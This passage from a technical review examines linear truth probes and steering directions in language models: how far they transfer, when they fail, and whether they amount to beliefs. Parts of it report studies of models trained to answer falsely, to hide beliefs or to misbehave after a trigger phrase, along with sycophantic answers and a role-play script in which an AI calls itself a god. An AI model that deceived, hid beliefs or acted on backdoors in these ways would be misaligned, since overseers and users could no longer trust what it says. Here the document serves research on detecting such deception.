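A probe trained on single city statements worked well on negated statements, on pairs joined by "and", and on lists of two cities, where a model can check each city without counting. But a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. When probes were trained and tested on the same task, nearly all of the drop in performance came between two cities and three, which suggests that the obstacle is counting rather than the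 length of the list.

Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Probes trained on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two, and worse still on problems with three. Probes trained on two-operation problems had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation problems. The false results were within 10 of the correct ones, so a rough estimate of the answer would not have been enough to tell them apart.

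The probe for one-step sums transferred better to statements about cities than to longer sums, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement. So the boundary seems to separate statements that the model can check in one or two steps from those that require it to track intermediate results, rather than facts from numbers. The same boundary appeared in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. They did not check how well the models judged the harder statements when asked, so the models may have been unable to judge them.

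This could also contribute to the failure on sycophancy, since many of the sycophancy questions come from university mathematics and physics, while the factual probes were trained on simple statements.

### Instructions, premises and conversations

A truth direction can also change with the text around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the probe directions for the two formats were almost perpendicular, while differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. Instructions also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalized weakly to simple city statements without instructions, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with them.

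Their control experiments suggest that the question itself has little effect on the direction. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction was close to that for bare statements. When they replaced the question with a nonsense sentence and kept "Answer:", the direction still turned, though less. With "Answer:" at the end, the probe reads the position where the model is about to respond, and Marks and Tegmark had found that activations at the end of such a prompt already encode the answer. The probe for bare statements may therefore detect an assessment of the statement, while the probe for prompts ending in "Answer:" detects a forthcoming "yes" or "no". A shared direction for "yes" would also explain the better transfer.

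A probe's output also depends on earlier statements in the prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put premises before a claim and measured how the output changed. In one example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere comes before a claim about whether its shortest days are in December or June. They trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B without any premises. When they tested it on prompts with premises, it gave an average probability of 0.78 to claims that followed from the premises and 0.24 to claims that contradicted them. The direction therefore reflects what the model can infer from a text as well as what it has memorized.

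But when Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, the probability moved about as far, up or down, as it had with the real premises. Training the probes on prompts with premises roughly halved this error. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports more stable results for Llama-3.1-8B, where giving wrong answers to three of five example questions in the prompt made almost no difference to the probes.

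A conversation can even reverse a probe's answers. Lampinen and colleagues first tested a conversation in which the user declares that "today is opposite day" and the model deliberately answers two questions wrongly. After this exchange, a factuality probe that had been fitted to Gemma 3 27B without any conversation scored false answers to new science questions as more factual than true ones. A probe trained with added opposite-day examples was more robust, but it still reversed on questions about consciousness after a scripted conversation on that topic.

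In another script, an AI described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, and the probe's scores for those questions reversed, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. Training the probe on one misleading context evidently did not make it reliable in another. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of the model and almost absent in the 4B version, so a test on small models could miss it.

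### Altered wording

In all of these transfer tests, researchers train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* instead retrained the probe after each alteration to the text, to test whether it could still find a truth signal. The alterations were typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation, and translation into French and Spanish.

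Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. The AUROC fell further the more that typos or changes to punctuation or word order reduced the probability the model assigned to the text. Translation lowered the AUROC more than these changes did, although the model assigned the translated text no lower a probability. Negation did not lower the AUROC, which supports the view that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not" because of their training data. On exam questions, the AUROC fell about as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly as for the whole set.

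The evidence does not establish the paper's conclusion that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. The probes read only the last token, at the layer that worked best for the unaltered statements. A model may need more layers to decode a misspelled sentence, and unusual word order changes which word comes last. Some alterations could also change a statement's meaning, for instance if a typo turns one name into another.

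### Interference or missing information

Retraining is also the best way to tell whether superposition could be responsible for a probe's failure on new data. If a probe trained on the new data succeeds, the activations contain a linear truth signal, and the old probe had the wrong direction for that data. This was the case for sycophancy, where a dedicated probe had an AUROC above 0.95, and for the seven question-answering tasks. Superposition can produce such failures even if there is only one truth vector, by tilting each probe differently. An XOR of truth with some property of the task can also produce them.

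Interference of this kind probably doesn't fully explain why probes fail on sycophancy. A difference-of-means probe should be less prone to tilting, but Ying and colleagues found that earlier probes, including one of this type, also failed on sycophancy. The probes would probably fail this way if the model represented "I am contradicting my own answer" separately from "this statement is false".

Superposition is a less likely cause when even a retrained probe does badly. In the earlier estimate, 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions leave a truth probe with an AUROC of almost 1. About 2,400 equally strong features would have to be active to reduce it to 0.82, the value for lists of five cities, and about 40,000 to reduce it to 0.59, which Poulis and colleagues report for three-step arithmetic with an instruction to judge. Adding three cities to a list can hardly activate thousands of features.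 If only 100 features were active, the truth vector would have to be about a fifth of its normal length to give 0.82 and a twentieth to give 0.59. More likely, the model has not reliably computed the answer by that layer and token, or it stores the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The same probably applies to statements with many typos.

The reversals in conversations need a different explanation, because the information is present and ordinary interference would not reverse it. Lampinen and colleagues compared the readouts for "Yes" and "No" after the same question. A feature that the conversation activates, such as "the topic is spirituality", adds the same amount to both readouts, so it cancels out of the difference. The order can reverse only if part of the activation depends on the answer and the conversation together. This part could be an XOR of truth and role, or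 a feature for what the current speaker would say, which matches the truth until the role changes.

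## Whether models use the truth direction

A probe can detect a property that the model does not use, such as colour in the clothing networks of Walker and colleagues, because the probe's weights are separate from the model's. A later layer uses the truth information in an activation only if its own weights make its output depend on that information.

To test whether a model uses the truth direction, researchers change its activations along that direction while it processes text and observe the output. Adding a vector along the direction tests whether the change is enough to alter an answer, and removing the activation's component along it tests whether the answer depends on that component. Both tests can be misleading. Adding a vector can produce activations that ordinary text never does, and removing the component can leave the answer unchanged because the model also represents the information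 along another direction.

### Turning false statements into true ones

In the best-known test, Marks and Tegmark used a prompt that labelled "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as FALSE and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" as TRUE. The prompt then gave a new statement from *sp_en_trans* and ended with "This statement is:". They changed the activations at the end of the new statement, in the layers where patching had changed the answer, adding a probe's vector if the statement was false and subtracting it if it was true.

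They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same readout as the average true one. For the difference of means, the scaled vector is the whole difference μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. The score for false statements, called the normalized indirect effect, is

(PD of shifted false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

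Suppose PD is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the shift raises PD for false statements to 0.37, the score is 0.77. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The score for true statements is calculated the same way, with the direction reversed. The table lists the false-to-true score first, then the true-to-false score.

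| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| *cities* and *neg_cities* | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| *larger_than* | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| *larger_than* and *smaller_than* | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
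| *likely* | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means from *cities* changed the model's answers far more than logistic regression did. Some of this gap comes from the scaling. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, the scaled logistic regression vector is only c times as long as the difference of means, and its component along the difference of means is only c² times as long. If the effect on the model's answers were proportional to that component alone, the scores of 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of means would imply a c of about 0.41, which is plausible because it is within the range that Sadeghi and Becker measured in other models. The gap is much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B.

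The directions came from statements about cities or numbers, and the test statements were about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on something common to these topics and more general than facts about places. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because shifts at successive layers can accumulate in the residual stream and may push the final activation well beyond those of ordinary true statements.

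The researchers also ask the model to judge the truth of the same statement whose activation they changed. A direction that made the model favour the word "TRUE" would pass this test too. They change the activation before the model starts its answer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

### Why directions from likely text also work

The texts in *likely*, the last row of the table, make no factual claims, and probes trained on them classify truth poorly. Yet their difference of means scored 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B, close to the scores of some truth directions. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in *sp_en_trans*, but they list the result among their open questions.

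The correlation can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression on the same texts scored only 0.05 and 0.08. A difference of means contains every feature that differs on average between the two groups. An improbable last word often makes a text wrong or nonsensical, so the difference between likely and unlikely texts could well include some of the truth vector. Logistic regression might give this part little weight if other features predict the labels better.

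A vector can classify statements poorly but still steer a model effectively, possibly because it mixes truth with other features. In classification, those other features vary from statement to statement and add noise to the result. In steering, the researcher adds the same vector every time, and it works if later layers respond to any part of it. A high steering score therefore does not show that a vector represents truth.

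Negated translations would be a better test, because their truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. A shift towards truth should make the model answer TRUE more often, while a shift towards likelihood or close association should make it answer TRUE less often if it takes account of "not". The published scores cover only affirmative translations.

### Steering what a model writes

Earlier the same year, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had used truth directions to change free-text answers. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, while many were at chance. At every token the model generated, they shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads towards the mean for true answers, by a multiple of the standard deviation along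 that direction.

Inference-time intervention raised Alpaca's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifting the activations further made answers more truthful but less helpful, since "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. The directions came from the same kind of questions as the TruthfulQA test, many of which invite a misconception, so the method may partly have made the model answer such questions more cautiously. Marks and Tegmark tested their directions on a different topic for this reason.

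Ying and colleagues asked whether general or specific directions steer better. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the MLP output at layer 15 of Llama-8B and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

Directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average (about 5% in the odds), and the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7%). The effects were largest where the model was already confident in the correct answer (+0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest and note that they changed the model's confidence without reliably flipping its answers.

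They suggest that the general direction might be a sum of specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the output. A probe along the sum could then monitor many domains even though no part of the model uses the sum itself. The joint probe (1, 1) from the earlier example is such a sum, with factual truth along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0, 1).

But adding a sum of directions should combine the effects of adding each one. If a layer reads factual truth with (1, 0), then adding (1, 1) raises its readout as much as adding (1, 0) does. For the result to be negative, another part of the sum must do harm. Ying and colleagues found that the direction specific to sycophancy hurt even more than the general one, and they think the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

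Their experiment cannot directly test whether the general directions are sums of the specific ones, because they removed the general directions from the activations before fitting the specific ones. This made the two kinds perpendicular, and a vector perpendicular to all the specific directions cannot be a sum of them. The explanation could still hold for the domains' original directions, before the removal. Researchers could check by steering with each original direction separately and then with their sum. They should also repeat the test with differences of means, since trained probe vectors often steer badly even when the model uses the feature.

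Superposition may add to the harm. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives a limit on how much intervening on one feature distorts a model's output, and the limit is tighter when the feature vectors are closer to perpendicular. A vector assembled from many domains has more chances to overlap with features unrelated to truth.

### Cones of directions

More than one direction can change a model's verdicts. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of perpendicular vectors v₁, …, vₖ such that every combination

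λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below 0

changes the answer. These combinations form a cone. The researchers asked models to judge simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and allowed only the answers "Yes" and "No". They trained the vectors with a loss that had three parts. Adding a vector had to make the model say "Yes" to false statements, removing it had to make the model say "No" to true ones, and neither was supposed to change the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

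They then drew 64 random combinations from each cone. The table shows how often an intervention switched a correct answer, in percent.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

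The larger models apparently have room for at least five such directions, while the smaller ones do not. But a single truth feature, read by later layers with a single vector, is enough to produce a five-dimensional cone. Suppose that vector is r = (v₁ + … + v₅)/√5. Each of the five vectors has an overlap of 0.45 with r, so adding enough of any of them, or of any combination in the cone, raises the readout.

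Removal is a stricter test. If the truth signal lies along r, removing v₁ deletes only a fifth of it, which should rarely switch an answer. However, activations also have a component along v₁ that true and false statements share, and removing that component lowers the readout for all of them. The model might then answer "No" to everything. That would count as a 100% switching rate on true statements, even though losing information about truth should not in itself bias the model toward "No".

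The vectors may therefore control the answer "Yes" more than the model's assessment of whether the statement is true. They worked best at the last token of the prompt and at 60% to 75% of the model's depth, where the model is about to respond. The last layer Marks and Tegmark used in LLaMA-2-13B was at 38%. Asking the models whether each statement is *false* would test this, because a truth direction should then have the opposite effect on "Yes".

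### Removing what a probe reads

A vector can steer a model even if many of the vector's components have little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues into the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the 16,384 latents by alignment with the probe vector, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

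The model was told to answer wrongly. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of its answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The probe-only latents changed the probe's readout about five times as much as the shared latents did.

This comparison favours the shared latents because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the other latents is more informative. One reason for it is that alignment doesn't measure whether a latent is active, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing. A selection that accounted for activity flipped 17.6% of answers.

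In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model did not become more accurate, so the intervention changed its answers without restoring honest ones.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test on 25 prompts where Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer. Removing the direction of a linear probe for falsehood never restored the true answer. It changed the output in three cases, no more than removing the direction of an unrelated word did. Removing the direction of the false answer's token restored the true answer in 11 cases. The probe evidently detected falsehood along a direction that had little to do with the suppression.

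In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe identified the truth with perfect accuracy in a model that reward training had taught to answer falsely in some contexts. Steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength in the main test. However, the shifts were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, and the model never answered truthfully in those contexts without steering, so a small influence on its answers could have gone unnoticed.

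### What would make it a belief

Even a direction that a model uses might not represent what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that labelled data cannot show whether it does. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, which excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices." Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected whether a statement was both true and commonly believed, or both true and easy to verify, would therefore score about as well as one that detected truth alone. But it would give wrong answers on disputed or unsettled questions, which are the ones people most want to ask.

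Requiring consistency, as CCS does, doesn't help much, since many properties other than truth are just as consistent, including "true and commonly believed".

A probe can also be accurate without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster who gets every share price right by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they don't match his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his original predictions.

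Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. They argue that a system trained only to predict tokens could track truth as a means to that goal, and that critics who say it cannot are confusing the system's goal with its means. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a different degree.

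Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right about facts the model should have learned. Truth directions do well on accuracy, at least for simple statements in models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Coherence requires consistent values for negations, paraphrases and combinations such as "A and B". Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements handle negation well, but even Bürger and colleagues' best classifier was much less accurate on statements joined by "and" or "or".

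Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction whose sign flips with the subject as two methods. By this standard, the opposite directions for *larger_than* and *smaller_than* in LLaMA-2-13B fail the uniformity requirement, as do the probes that don't transfer to sycophantic answers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic criterion because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for people to decode.

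The last criterion, use, is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's intervention as the kind of evidence that would support it, but their example sets a stricter test. In it, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, it has used the changed value to make a decision. The verdict experiments do not show this kind of use. *Inference-Time Intervention* changed free-text answers, but its push was not tied to any particular fact.

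How a changed belief should affect a model's output also depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they say opposite things. Without knowing the aim, researchers cannot tell which change in the output would show that the model uses the truth direction. Smith and Chughtai (2025) raise a related problem with models trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase. Such a model might be deceiving strategically or just executing a conditioned reflex, and they think claims about its beliefs may be underdetermined.

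*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested activation probes on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Probes that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. The probes' drop in performance shows that they were not dependable measures of belief, though better probes might be.

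Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within one conversation, where a belief should change only in response to relevant information. Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play could reverse a factuality probe's scores, even though a script in which an AI calls itself a god provides little evidence about a topic such as chakras. They also report that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A direction that behaves like belief when a model reads isolated statements may therefore function differently when the model plays a character.

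### Grading the claims

Belief is a hard standard to meet, and most studies of truth directions need only weaker claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, and the last column of the table applies them to truth.

| Level | What it claims | Evidence for truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better than a guess made without the activation | Strong |
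| 2. Accessibility | A given type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Strong for linear probes on simple statements |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own vector | Weak, because methods and datasets give different vectors |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activation | Little, since steering and removal do not test this |
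| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Good for verdicts, uncertain for the pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts new effects inside the model and in its behaviour | Very limited |

A probe alone supports the first two levels. Interventions address the fifth, but they do not automatically establish the third. The difference-of-means vector from the *likely* dataset changed the model's verdicts even though it is not a plausible truth vector, so an effect on behaviour is not enough to identify a feature. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the levels as separate commitments, where establishing one level does not establish the ones below it.

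The fifth level is difficult mainly because the effect must occur "through the claimed pathway." To establish this, researchers would have to find the later components that read the direction and show that the effect disappears when those components no longer receive the change.

At the sixth level, the explanation must predict cases it was not fitted to. The hypothesis of a shared truth direction correctly predicted that a vector from *cities* would change verdicts on statements about Spanish words. It did not predict the success of *likely*, or that adding *smaller_than* to *larger_than* would make the difference of means classify better but steer worse in LLaMA-2-13B. The umbrella example would be a good next test because the explanation predicts which recommendation should change and which unrelated ones should stay the same.
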